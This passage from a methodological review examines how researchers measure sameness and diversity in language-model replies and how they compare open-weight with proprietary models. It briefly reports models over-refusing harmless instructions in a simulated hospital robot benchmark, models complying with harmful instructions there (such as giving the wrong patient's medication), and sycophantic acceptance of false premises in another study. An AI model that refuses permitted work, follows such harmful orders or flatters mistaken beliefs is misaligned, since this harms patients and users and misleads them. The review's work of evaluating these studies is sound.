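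The larger problem is that cosine similarity is a mediocre measure of whether two replies share an idea. Schaeffer and colleagues tested it on 15 prompts, using labels that a language model had assigned from the text alone. For the median prompt, a randomly chosen pair of replies with the same idea had a higher similarity than a randomly chosen pair with different ideas about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

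Effective rank asks a different question, namely in how many directions the replies differ. Statistical software can break the spread of a cloud of embeddings into perpendicular directions and calculate the variance along each. If $p_i$ is the share of the total variance in direction $i$, the effective rank is

$$\text{ER} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

Effective rank uses the effective-number formula with directions in place of kinds of answer. If a model's responses have only two distinct embeddings, one for rivers and one for thieves, all the variance lies along the line between them, so the effective rank is 1 whether the responses split 80–20 or 50–50.

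Effective rank uses only shares of the variance, so it ignores how large the variance is. Of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tested, time had the lowest within-model $Q$ but the second-highest within-model effective rank. The models' replies about time clustered tightly around the river, and their small differences went in many directions.

Many of those directions may only reflect differences in wording. When the prompt told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the effective rank of the pooled replies rose from 43.7 to 120.2. The effective number of ideas, as labelled by a language model, rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could be chance. But the labeller couldn't match many of the poetic replies to any common idea, so it may have missed some new ones. Effective rank also depends on sample size, since 50 replies can differ in at most 49 directions. Models can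 only be compared on it if each gives the same number of replies.

### Scoring answers on a scale

When two values conflict, a team may care more about which one the replies favor than about whether the replies differ. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) includes a request for a paragraph, with no caveats, telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs. Here, doing the task as instructed conflicts with serving the business well. A model can write the paragraph as asked, add a warning, or decline.

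Zhang and colleagues first had Claude 4 Opus write a rubric for each request, describing seven possible responses that ranged from strongly opposing a value (0) to strongly favouring it (6). They then matched the replies of 12 models to the rubric. If $r_m^v$ is the score of model $m$ on value $v$, and $\bar{r}^v$ is the average score of the $M$ models, the disagreement on a request is the larger of the two standard deviations:

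$$\max_{v}\sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\left(r_m^v-\bar{r}^v\right)^2}$$

They count a score of 1.5 or more as high disagreement. A standard deviation that large guarantees at least two models are three or more points apart, for example one that favours a value and one that is neutral or opposed.

The reverse isn't true, because the same gap in scores produces a larger standard deviation when the models split evenly than when one differs from the rest. If six models score 1 and six score 4, the standard deviation is exactly 1.5. If eleven score 3 and one scores 6, the gap is still three points but the standard deviation is only 0.83. A single outlier among 12 models reaches the threshold only if it is at the opposite end of the scale from all the others. Individual scores are therefore the better place to look for one model that behaves oddly.

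The measure also treats all steps on the rubric as equal, though going from a caveat to a refusal may matter far more to a user than going from one caveat to two. With one score per model, it also includes sampling noise.

### Distances between models

The measures so far describe a group of replies or models. To find out which models resemble each other, researchers need a distance between each pair. In *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026) calculate several kinds of distance using one reply from each of 32 models to each of 10,000 prompts.

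Their simplest measure is the mean per-prompt distance. For each prompt $i$, it takes the straight-line distance between the two models' embedded replies, and then averages over the $N$ prompts:

$$d(A,B)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert x_i^A-x_i^B\rVert$$

This comparison assumes that both models answered the same prompts, and that one reply represents a model's behaviour on a prompt. The second assumption is weak because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If the river and thief embeddings are one unit apart, and models A and B give different answers 68% of the time, their expected distance is 0.68. But two copies of model A also differ 32% of the time, so model A's expected distance from itself is 0.32. Averaging over 10,000 prompts doesn't remove this distance, because it is positive on every prompt where the model's answers vary. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge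 that their distances include this variability.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can remove it if there are several replies to each prompt. It uses a kernel, a function $k$ that scores the closeness of two embeddings from 1 for identical ones down towards 0 for distant ones. It then compares the average closeness within each set of replies with the average closeness across the two sets:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(x,x')} + \overline{k(y,y')} - 2\,\overline{k(x,y)}$$

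For the river and the thief, suppose that $k$ is 1 when two answers match and 0 otherwise. Two replies from model A match 68% of the time, as do two from model B. A reply from A matches one from B 32% of the time. The squared discrepancy is therefore 0.68 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.32 = 0.72. For two copies of the same model, the terms cancel and the discrepancy is 0.

| Pair of models | Expected mean per-prompt distance | Squared MMD |
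|---|---|---|
| A and B (80–20 and 20–80) | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| A and a copy of A | 0.32 | 0 |
| Two models that both split 50–50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Always river and always thief | 1 | 2 |

These values assume unlimited replies. With only a few replies from each model, even identical models will show a small discrepancy. MMD also depends on a sensible choice of kernel. If the kernel counts embeddings as close only when they are almost identical, every rewording looks like a new answer. If it is too lenient, replies about rivers and replies about thieves look the same.

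Qiao and colleagues instead use MMD to compare the two models' replies to each prompt, with a separate embedding for every token. This preserves detail that a single embedding of the whole reply would average away, but sampling noise remains because there is still only one reply per model. When replies are short, the result can also be a badly biased estimate of how the models differ in general.

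The Gromov-Wasserstein discrepancy drops the assumption that replies must match prompt by prompt. It starts from two tables, $C^A$ and $C^B$, which hold the dissimilarity between every pair of replies from the same model. It then looks for the matching $\pi$ of A's replies to B's that makes the two tables agree as closely as possible:

$$\text{GW}(A,B)=\min_{\pi}\sum_{a,b,c,d}\left(C^A_{ab}-C^B_{cd}\right)^2\pi_{ac}\,\pi_{bd}$$

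The calculation treats two models as similar if their replies form the same overall pattern, even if the replies differ. This is like turning one unlabelled map over another until the towns line up. The calculation can therefore miss real disagreement. If model A answers "river" to one prompt and "fire" to another, and model B does the opposite, the discrepancy is zero although they disagree on both. The calculation is also slow, so Qiao and colleagues ran it on 256 of their 10,000 prompts.

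The per-prompt measures are the relevant ones for a buyer who wants to know whether a new model will answer customers as the old one did. Researchers who can obtain exact probabilities from the models can also compare the likelihoods that the models assign to the same fixed texts.

### Checking the measurements

Repeating the calculation with a second embedding model takes little compute and shows whether a result depends on one company's embedding model. Qiao and colleagues re-embedded all 320,000 replies with three other embedding models. Across the 496 pairs of models, the new distances had a rank correlation of 0.92 to 0.93 with the original ones, even when the embedding model was 73 times smaller. Among other distance measures, token-level MMD ranked the pairs almost exactly as the mean per-prompt distance did (0.98). Gromov-Wasserstein agreed less well (0.77), as one would expect, because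 it ignores which prompt a reply belongs to.

Rankings may carry over between embedding models, but raw similarity values don't. Schaeffer and colleagues report a mean within-model similarity of 0.805, which becomes 0.831 for the same replies under a second embedding model, so a fixed cut-off such as 0.8 means something different for each embedding model. Comparing embedding models also can't reveal errors they share. They all process the same sampled replies, and they may all place "take both pills" close to "don't take both pills".

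Only people can settle whether two replies say the same thing, and they don't always agree. Wright and colleagues had two annotators rate 100 of their clusters of claims from 1 to 5, and the correlation between their ratings was just 0.44. A third annotator broke the ties. The language-model judge used on a larger sample had a correlation of 0.68 with the resulting human ratings. It gave the clusters an average of 4.17 out of 5, and judged that about 14% of the unclustered claims it checked belonged in an existing cluster. Counting those claims separately makes responses look more diverse than they are.

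The labels for the time metaphors have had less human scrutiny. Apart from 15 worked examples labelled by hand, Claude Fable 5 assigned the labels and other instances of the same model checked them. In a blind test on 100 of the 750 replies, the second reader's main label was always among the original labels once synonyms were merged. This shows that the labels are consistent, but not that people would group the metaphors in the same way, so Schaeffer and colleagues describe the labels as model-induced.

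Raw agreement between judges can overstate their reliability, because some of it happens by chance. Zhang and colleagues asked three models whether replies complied with OpenAI's published rules for its models, and each pair of judges agreed about 70% of the time. Judges who gave each verdict equally often, but at random, would have agreed about half the time. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42. Much of the disagreement came from different readings of the rules, so adding more judges wouldn't have fixed it. The test covered only compliance, so the reliability of the 0–6 value scores needs a separate check.

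Labelling errors distort a comparison of models most when they affect one model more than another. A labeller who splits ideas too finely for every model raises all the scores but may not change the ranking. If this happens only in long replies, though, the wordier model will look more diverse. The team can test for this by having people label a sample of each model's replies without knowing which model wrote them, then using their labels to compare the labeller's error rates across models.

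## Judging whether similar answers show convergence

Two strangers who each write a metaphor about time will both mention time, stop after a sentence or two, and may well both compare time to a river. An embedding model would place their metaphors close together even though neither writer copied the other. A similarity score therefore can't show that language models have converged until someone compares it with a reference level, which can be the similarity expected without convergence or the similarity between people's answers on the same task. The main dispute about whether language models all give the same answers is largely about which reference level to use.

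### The Artificial Hivemind study

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, argue that individual models repeat themselves and different models repeat one another. Earlier tests of variety mostly used narrow tasks, such as naming a random number. Jiang and colleagues instead built Infinity-Chat, a collection of 26,070 open-ended requests from real users' conversations with GPT-4. They took 100 requests that people had checked for open-endedness and sampled 50 replies to each from every model. The study covers more than 70 models, 25 of them in detail.

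The models ran at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9, which means they drew each word only from the most likely words that together hold 90% of the probability. Leaving out the least likely words tends to reduce variety, so this cutoff may account for some of the repetition Jiang and colleagues found, although they describe the settings as highly random.

In 79% of cases, a model's 50 replies to the same request had a mean pairwise similarity above 0.8. Replies from different models were nearly as similar, averaging from 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with one of Alibaba's Qwen models and 0.81 with GPT-4o. The study's baseline, the similarity of replies paired at random from the whole collection, was between 0.1 and 0.2.

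Some replies shared whole phrases. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a social media page about success and wealth. The Qwen example is weaker evidence of convergence across the industry, because one company trained both models.

The best-known example is the request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted the 1,250 replies from the 25 models on a flat map and saw two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". For each request, they also found the 50 most similar replies and counted how many models had written them. The average was about eight, whereas all 50 would come from a single model if every model had its own distinct way of answering.

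Jiang and colleagues conclude from this that combining different models may add less variety than people hope, and that constant exposure to uniform text could narrow human thinking in the long run. They also tried min-p, a sampling method that its inventors had promoted as a way to increase variety. It reduced the most extreme repetition, but most of the similarity remained, so they argue that developers need to solve the problem in training.

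### Two clusters or one dominant answer

The two-dimensional map of time metaphors shows only the two directions in which the embeddings vary most, so groups that are far apart in other directions can overlap on it. When Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer models, the top two directions accounted for between 25% and 41% of the variance, depending on the topic and the embedding model.

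Jiang and colleagues shared the replies of 43 of the original models, which allowed a direct check. One clustering method found 42 or 44 clusters among the 2,150 time metaphors, depending on how many dimensions it used. Two other methods found five and four. None of the methods found two clusters, but because the counts for the same replies ranged from 4 to 44, they reflect the clustering methods more than the models.

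Labelling each reply by what it compared time to is more informative. The river appeared in 90.2% of the original models' replies and 80.5% of the newer models'. Among the original models' replies, the thief came second with 4.5%, and all the weaving metaphors together made up 3.3%. The remaining replies contained many rarer comparisons, although a single model that answered with long brainstorming lists supplied nearly half of the 144 kinds. The replies therefore show one dominant metaphor and a long tail of rare ones. This corrects the original account but hardly makes the models look more varied, since two sizeable clusters would have been less repetitive.

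Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the tail affects which remedy would work. If the models already produce rare metaphors without encouragement, a change of prompt can make those metaphors more common, whereas two clusters with no tail would require a change to the models themselves. The claim about two clusters is too strong, because a model may well give an answer on request that it never gives unprompted. The study also found the tail in the pool and didn't test whether each model has its own. In the newer pool, much of the tail came from the five models that listed several metaphors.

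### A stricter reference level

The random pairs in the Hivemind study mostly combine replies to different requests. One reply might introduce an invented religion while the other explains what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. On-topic replies to the same request will be more similar than that, whoever writes them, so exceeding this baseline doesn't show convergence.

A better reference is the similarity between replies that answer the same request with different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. These replies share a topic, a language, a rough length and a conversational tone, but not an idea. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated this similarity in two ways, using the original models' replies. For 15 requests, they used a language model to label each reply with its core idea. For 50 requests, they clustered the replies' embeddings and treated replies from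 different clusters as different ideas.

| Pairs of replies | Median similarity | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different requests | about 0.11 | almost none | 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas (labelled by a language model) | 0.703 | 54% | 20% |
| Same request, different clusters of embeddings | 0.723 | 61% | 32% |
| Same request, all pairs from one model, with min-p sampling | not given | 81% | 61.2% |

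The last row comes from Jiang and colleagues. A similarity above 0.7 means very little, because more than half of the pairs with different ideas reach it. A similarity above 0.8 means somewhat more, since replies from one model exceed it two to three times as often as replies with different ideas do. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that this excess is real and survives their stricter test.

The size of the excess is uncertain. The two sets of pairs differ in more than their ideas, because one comes from sampling single models repeatedly with min-p and the other from a pool of models. The floor of 0.70 to 0.72 may also be too high, hiding some of the convergence, if models share a style that makes even different ideas sound alike. Replies to different requests were about as similar when they came from one model (0.111) as when they came from different models (0.109), so style alone adds almost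 nothing to similarity across topics. It could still matter within a topic, and finding out would require a comparison with human replies.

The excess is also hard to interpret. Suppose that 90% of same-idea pairs and 20% of different-idea pairs exceed 0.8. If 61% of all pairs exceed it, about 59% of the pairs must share an idea. Two people would sometimes share an idea too, so this figure alone doesn't show how unusual the repetition is. The stricter reference separates the effect of sharing a topic from that of sharing an idea, but it doesn't show how often to expect independent writers to share one.

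The between-model results weaken more than the within-model results do. An average similarity of 0.71 between two models is about the same as the similarity between replies that express different ideas, so it is no evidence that the models share any. The average of 0.82 for DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen is harder to explain this way. The count of eight models among the 50 most similar replies also lacks a reference, because nobody has measured the count for 25 writers known to be varied. Perfectly distinct models would give a count of one, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that models with no distinguishing features would give about 22.

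### What remains of the Hivemind claim

The measured repetition within individual models is well established. Schaeffer and colleagues found almost the same average similarity in their newer models, so the result isn't specific to models from 2024 and early 2025. Both sets of time metaphors are also heavily concentrated on the river. But the two-cluster description is wrong, and a similarity score above 0.8 doesn't show that two replies share an idea.

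The conclusion about training is unsupported. The original study did not test whether any change in training helps. Other sampling methods may increase variety even if min-p does not, and a reanalysis of human ratings collected by min-p's inventors found no sign that min-p increases diversity. Rewording the prompt did raise the measured diversity in the reanalysis.

Jiang and colleagues concede in their discussion that some convergence is statistically expected, that embeddings may miss part of the variation in creative writing, and that their study doesn't identify a cause. These concessions don't address the most serious gap, which is the lack of human replies. The study would need them to support the claim that AI will narrow human expression, because that claim compares models with people.

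People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so a model that keeps choosing that metaphor may have collapsed onto one answer or may be reproducing what people usually write. Even identical answers can reflect common usage, as when most English speakers complete "as busy as a" with "bee".

### Comparing models with people

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave people and language models the same three creativity tests. In the Alternative Uses Test, participants list as many creative uses as possible for a book, fork, table, hammer or pair of pants. Forward Flow measures how far a participant's chain of thoughts moves from a starting word such as "candle" or "toaster". In the Divergent Association Task, participants list ten nouns that are as unrelated as possible. Using several objects and starting words in the first two tests makes it less likely that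 one odd item drives the result.

*Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (Sedaghat Payam, 2026) reports that Wenger and Kenett (2026) found models' answers to be more similar to each other than people's answers were. The Hivemind study lacks this comparison with people. But the tests call for short answers to artificial tasks, and a list of unrelated nouns is a poor guide to how varied a model's essays or advice will be.

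In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) used longer and more natural texts. They collected 44 prompts from a Reddit forum for amateur fiction, with two human stories for each, all 200 to 300 words long and with at least 100 upvotes. Each pair was posted within 15 minutes, so the later writer was unlikely to have borrowed from the earlier one. Ten models, including three checkpoints from the training of one small model, then each wrote two stories per prompt.

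Judges saw a reference story and two candidates, and chose the candidate with the more similar narrative. This is easier than rating a story's creativity, and two annotators agreed on 86% of 100 such sets. When a model wrote the reference and the candidates came from a person and a different model, the annotators chose the model's story 91% of the time. When a person wrote the reference, they chose a model's story over another person's in 8 of 11 sets.

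The two results show that human stories are further from each other than from model stories, and that model stories are further from human stories than from each other. Together, these mean that human stories differ from each other more than model stories do, at least on average. The 8 out of 11 is the least certain part of this argument, because if each comparison were a coin toss, the models would be favoured at least that often 11% of the time.

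The automatic comparisons give it more support. Thennal D K and Hatzel had GPT-5 split every story into its themes, actions and outcomes, then compared the embeddings of these parts. This method agreed with the human annotators 82% of the time. When the reference story was written by a human, the other human story was rated as closer than a model's only 31% of the time. That figure comes from many comparisons, but they all rely on the same 44 pairs of human stories.

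Thennal D K and Hatzel suggest that the strongest models write something like the average human story, which would explain why a person's story resembles a model's more than another person's. Suppose that two human stories sit at −1 and 1 on a line and the model's story sits at 0. The model's story is one unit from each human story, while the human stories are two units from each other. A typical story can thus resemble every human story fairly well, even though a collection of such stories has none of the variety found in human stories.

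A second automatic test fits this explanation. GPT-5 judged the stories directly, and only its most confident verdicts counted. When the alternatives were stories from four frontier models, it picked the other human story 7% of the time. When they came from checkpoints of a small 7-billion-parameter model, it picked the human story half the time, presumably because that model's stories were unlike anything people wrote. The percentages therefore depend on which models are compared, so 31% isn't a fixed measure of human diversity.

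The human stories may also be unusually varied. People on the forum choose which prompts to answer, and probably answer when they have an idea they like. Readers then vote, and may favor surprising stories over predictable ones. A comparison with ordinary people who had to answer every prompt might well show a smaller gap.

A fair comparison also sets agreement between different models against agreement between different people. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) criticises an earlier design that compared one model's consistency across two runs with the agreement between two people. The story study includes a comparison of this kind. When one candidate came from the same model as the reference, the automatic method chose it 80% to 90% of the time for most models, compared with 31% for the human pairs. The gap exists partly because each human pair has two authors.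 When different models are compared, they still look more alike than people do.

*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* reports that models of different families and sizes largely agree on which information in a text matters most, but agree only weakly with human ratings. A person who asks three models what to keep in a summary might take their agreement as confirmation when all three have made the same mistake.

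### Similar prompts as a reference

When no suitable human texts exist, a researcher can compare stories written for the same prompt with stories for similar prompts. Sedaghat Payam did this with 51,240 existing stories, one by each of five models for each of 10,248 prompts. The analysis describes each story by 213 narrative features, such as who narrates it, whether events appear in order, and how the conflict ends. For each pair of models, it measures the distance between their stories for the same prompt, and then the distance between one model's story and the other's stories for the three most similar prompts.

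Stories for the same prompt were 41% closer together than stories for similar prompts. This comparison is far stricter than one with random pairs, since a detective story is at least compared with others on the same subject. But the 41% still combines any convergence by the model with the effect of sharing a prompt. A prompt about a lighthouse keeper who finds a letter settles some of the plot, so two people following it would also write more similar stories than two people following similar prompts. The matched prompts weren't very close either, with an average similarity of 0.67 between a prompt and its nearest neighbour.

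Sedaghat Payam tried to remove the features that each prompt dictates by measuring how similar the prompt was to a description of each feature. The result barely changed, from 0.409 to 0.406. This offers only limited reassurance, because the main version of the check removed only about two of the 213 features per prompt. Near the cut-off, the automatic method also matched the author's judgment only 62% of the time. Sedaghat Payam counts the result as convergence relative to the matched prompts and doesn't claim to have found a tendency independent of the prompt. The human originals in the stories' source couldn't serve as independent answers, because the prompts were derived from them.

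### Similar content in a different form

All the comparisons so far either reduce each pair of texts to one number or judge only the narrative. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measures similarity in 25 ways, including meaning, wording, grammar, length, layout, and opening and closing phrases.

The researchers first checked which kinds of similarity people notice. Eight annotators rated 90 pairs of replies to Infinity-Chat requests, with three ratings per pair. They rated overall similarity first, then similarity of meaning and of form in a second round. Meaning mattered most to the overall ratings, but form contributed separately. The embedding similarity of whole replies correlated with the meaning ratings at 0.42 and with the form ratings at 0.14, and the second correlation wasn't statistically significant. Matching the replies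 sentence by sentence with the same embedding model raised the correlation with meaning to 0.61. One pair had an embedding similarity of 0.85, but the annotators rated its similarity 2 out of 5 overall and 1 out of 5 for form.

Qiu and colleagues then compared 18 models on 279 requests, collecting at least 30 replies from each model to each request. For every measure, they calculated the average distance between two replies from the same model, from different models, and from a random pair across all requests and models. They normalised the between-model distance against the other two to give a score that is 1 if replies from different models are as close as repeated replies from one model, and 0 if they are as far apart as random pairs.

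| Measure | Same model | Different models | Random pair | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of the whole reply | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Sentence-by-sentence match | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 |
| Length (characters) | 486 | 1,511 | 2,296 | 0.433 |
| Shared word sequences (BLEU) | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
| Use of headers | 0.080 | 0.404 | 0.507 | 0.242 |
| Opening phrase | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.115 |

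The models' answers are similar in content but differ in wording and layout. Two replies from the same model typically differ in length by about 500 characters, and two replies from different models by about 1,500. Someone who replaces one model with another can expect broadly familiar content that looks quite different.

The embedding score of 0.905 should be read with caution because it uses the same lenient reference as the Hivemind study. Random pairs mostly answer different requests, so their distance of 0.895 makes every other difference look small. Yet answers from different models are 74% further apart than answers from the same model. With a stricter reference distance of 0.3, the same data would give a score of only 0.62. Qiu and colleagues recognise that random pairs aren't a strict upper limit for every measure, and recommend using the score only to rank the measures against each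 other.

Trends over time also depend on the measure. For 15 models from five families, released between 2024 and 2026, the embedding distance between models fell by 10%, which suggests convergence, but the sentence-by-sentence distance rose by 9.6% and the models' closing phrases became much more distinctive. The distance between models rose on 14 of the 21 measures that changed significantly. The distance within models fell on 17 of 22, so each model became more repetitive. The models also changed in size and design over those years, so the trend has no single cause.

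Post-training probably contributes to the shared content. Qiu and colleagues compared two models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, at successive stages of it. The embedding distance between them fell from 0.252 after training on example responses to 0.172 after training on preferences and 0.164 after training on problems with checkable answers, while their use of headers and their opening and closing phrases became less similar. Two models are too few to generalise from, but the results suggest that preference training can make content more uniform without doing the same to style.

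### Choosing a reference level for a comparison

The team in the worked design wants to know whether open-weight models vary more than proprietary ones. It can answer that without human replies, because both groups answer the same prompts and any similarity that a prompt causes affects both. The team should report differences in meaning and differences in form separately. Otherwise one group could look more varied just because some of its models use headers and others don't.

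To claim that either group of models is too uniform, the team needs human answers for comparison. If 20 people answered each of the 100 prompts, the team would have 2,000 human replies. To compare different people with different models, it should draw one reply from each model and repeat the draw many times. Each draw would give only eight replies per prompt. Repeated replies from one model have no good human equivalent, because a person who answers the same question 20 times remembers the earlier answers and may deliberately avoid them.

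The people also have to write the replies themselves. Schaeffer and colleagues crowdsourced a small set of human answers to three prompts but left it out of their results because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

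## Comparing open-weight with proprietary models

The team can compare its results with six studies, though none used matched pairs. Only one reports results separately for open-weight and proprietary models, and it measures safety, not variety. The other five include both kinds of model for other reasons, so their evidence about how the two kinds differ is incidental and often comes from only a few proprietary models.

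### Harmful instructions to a hospital robot

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested 72 models as the controller of a robot in a simulated patient room. The system prompt described three patients, a nurse, a visitor, the equipment and 11 actions the robot could take. Each model received harmful instructions, such as to ignore a sounding emergency alarm or to give patient A the medication labelled for patient B, and could refuse or return a plan of action. GPT-5.4 read every exchange and judged whether the response violated the American Medical Association's ethical principles. A model's violation rate is the share of its 270 responses that GPT-5.4 judged to be violations.

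The median violation rate was 23.7% for the 26 proprietary models and 72.8% for the 46 open-weight ones. The middle half of the proprietary models' rates also spanned a considerably narrower range than that of the open-weight models, and all of it lay below the open-weight median. The main exception among the proprietary models was the old GPT-3.5 Turbo, at 93.3%.

A model that refuses everything would score perfectly on this test, so the researchers also gave every model a harmless version of each instruction. On average, models refused 11.9% of these, and the refusal rate was almost unrelated to the violation rate (a correlation of −0.10). Blanket refusal therefore doesn't explain the gap between the groups. It may explain some differences between versions of the same product, because the Claude and Gemini models with the lowest violation rates tended to refuse harmless instructions more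 often, with Claude Opus 4.6 refusing a third of them.

The judging may be unreliable because GPT-5.4 was both the judge and one of the tested models, and the two researchers checked only 45 responses by hand. Still, the judge would have to be very biased to produce a gap of 49 percentage points.

The makeup of the groups is a bigger problem. All the proprietary models come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The open-weight models range from 0.6 billion to 685 billion parameters, and 14 of the 46 are medical versions of general models. A group this mixed would probably have a wider spread of violation rates even if access made no difference.

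Newer models had lower violation rates in both groups. The fitted trend lines were roughly parallel, with the proprietary line lower throughout, so release date alone doesn't account for the gap. Size might account for much of the rest. In a regression on 45 open-weight models, the average violation rate was 69.2%. The predicted rate fell by 10.5 points for each standard deviation of size (on a logarithmic scale) and by 13 points for each standard deviation of release date. An open-weight model two standard deviations above average on both would have a predicted rate of about 22%, close to the proprietary median. That is a long extrapolation, and nobody can check it against the proprietary models without knowing their sizes. The regression left out the proprietary models, so it can't estimate the effect of being open-weight or proprietary.

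Google's models allow a comparison within one developer. The proprietary Gemini models had an average violation rate of 28.0%, and the open-weight Gemma models averaged 64.4%. Model size could explain the gap, though, because Gemma's rates varied widely, with a standard deviation of 25 points, and the family includes a one-billion-parameter model that violated the principles more than 80% of the time.

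The researchers also added reminders to be a responsible AI before and after the request for the 17 models with violation rates above 80%. The average rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%, and one medical version of Gemma refused 96.3% of the harmless instructions, up from 7.0%. Because the researchers chose these models for their high violation rates, the results don't show whether open-weight models in general respond less to such reminders.

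### Social bias

Open-weight and proprietary models overlap on social bias. *Bias Similarity Measurement* (Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr, 2026) compared 26 open-weight models with four proprietary ones: GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The main test uses multiple-choice questions about short scenes. For example, a scene might mention an older and a younger colleague, followed by a question about which of them struggled with the new software. The options are the older colleague, the younger one and "unknown", which is correct if the scene doesn't give enough information to tell.

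For these ambiguous questions, let $a$ be the share of correct answers, $n$ the number of answers other than "unknown", and $b$ the number of those that follow the stereotype. The bias score is

$$s = 100\,(1-a)\left(\frac{2b}{n}-1\right)$$

A score of 100 means a stereotyped answer every time, −100 means the opposite of the stereotype every time, and 0 means no overall lean. Models that behave very differently can have the same score. A model that answers "unknown" to 80 of 100 questions and gives the stereotyped answer to 15 of the other 20 scores 100 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 10. A model that never answers "unknown" and gives 55 stereotyped answers also scores 100 × 1 × 0.1 = 10, although a smaller share of its definite answers are stereotyped.

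The second column of scores below covers questions where the scene does settle the matter. That score leaves out the factor for accuracy.

| Model | Access | Ambiguous questions | Settled questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Open-weight | 0.07 | −1.50 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Open-weight | −0.15 | −1.44 |
| GPT-5 mini | Proprietary | 0.21 | 1.10 |
| GPT-4o mini | Proprietary | 0.47 | 2.66 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Proprietary | 2.37 | 3.07 |
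| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Proprietary | −4.17 | −5.54 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Open-weight | 15.71 | 30.97 |

Some of the open-weight models are among the most neutral and others are among the most biased, while the proprietary models fall in between. But each score averages several kinds of bias, so a model that leans toward stereotypes on gender and against them on religion could still score as neutral.

Jeong and colleagues conclude that open-weight models can match or exceed proprietary ones on this test, and they call comparisons between developers observational. Both points seem fair. However, they write in their abstract that Gemma 3 is as fair as GPT-4, when the closest model they tested was the smaller GPT-4o mini.

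The same data also allow a comparison between base models and their instruction-tuned versions. This comparison is much better controlled, because each pair has the same developer, size and starting weights, so the difference comes from post-training. Tuning cut the ambiguous score of Llama 3.1 8B from 18.59 to 1.38, but raised the score of Llama 3.2 3B from 11.95 to 15.71. Much of the improvement came from answering "unknown" more often. Many of the tuned models showed stereotyped preferences again on a second test, which offered only two people to choose from. GPT-4o mini often answered "unknown" on the first test but tended to choose women on the second.

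In the robot study, Gemini did much better than Gemma at refusing harmful instructions, but on these questions Gemma 3 27B was closer to neutral than either Gemini model. The studies used different versions of Gemini, so this isn't a strict reversal. It still makes a general ranking of open-weight and proprietary models look doubtful, since the order may depend on the behaviour tested.

### Going along with a false premise

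*Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Pei, Zhen and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models with 21 prompts on reasoning, sycophancy, communication style and sensitivity to wording. Sycophancy here means going along with a user's mistaken claim, and one prompt tests it by asking for help planning a drone flight to the ice wall at the edge of a flat Earth.

Among the nine largest models, reasoning scores were uniformly high, but resistance to sycophancy ranged from 0.25 to 1, and this variation didn't match the divide between open-weight and proprietary models. The proprietary Claude Opus 4.1 and the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B both received the top score, and the proprietary Grok-4 received the lowest.

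The evidence is thin. The sycophancy score comes from two prompts worth up to two points each, and Grok-4 earned one point out of four. Claude Opus 4.1 graded all the replies, including its own. Gemini 2.5 Pro, another of the tested models, led the design and analysis under human guidance. The reasoning scores may be high only because the prompts were too easy to separate the best models. Pei and colleagues plausibly attribute the differences in sycophancy to developers' training choices, but they didn't vary the training.

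The base version of Llama 3.1 405B couldn't follow the prompts at all, while the tuned version earned full marks for correcting false premises. This result was incidental, but it is more informative because the two versions share the same developer, size and access.

### A map of 32 models

The studies so far compare models on a few chosen traits. The August 2026 map by Qiao and colleagues compares their answers in general, using the average distance between the embeddings of two models' replies to the same 10,000 prompts. It covers 32 models from six families: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Qwen and Mistral.

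For 21 of the 32 models, the nearest neighbour is from the same family. If nearest neighbours were chosen at random, only about five models would have one from their own family. With other embedding models, the count is between 19 and 22. Knowing a model's developer therefore reveals a good deal about how it answers.

The map is much less informative about access, because in most families access doesn't vary separately from the developer. All the Claude and Gemini models are proprietary, and all the Llama models are open-weight. The Qwen and Mistral families contain both kinds, so they could help separate the effect of access from that of the developer. If the open-weight Qwen models were closer to the proprietary Qwen models than to the open-weight Llama models, that would suggest the developer matters more. The distances needed for this check already exist, but the paper doesn't sort its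 results by access.

The map also suggests that model families are becoming more alike. Models released later tend to have a smaller average distance to all the models in other families (correlation −0.52).

GPT-2 may be responsible for much of that correlation. OpenAI released it in 2019, more than three years before the next-oldest model in the study, and it is a plain text predictor with no training as an assistant. It has by far the largest average distance from the other models, and leaving it out would cut the variance of the release dates by about 70%. If GPT-2 accounted for about 39% of the variance in distance, which is quite possible for such an extreme outlier, it would produce a correlation of −0.52 even with no trend among the other 31 models. Qiao and colleagues don't report the correlation without GPT-2. Fourteen of the release dates are approximate, which hardly matters over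 seven years but could obscure a trend among the recent models.

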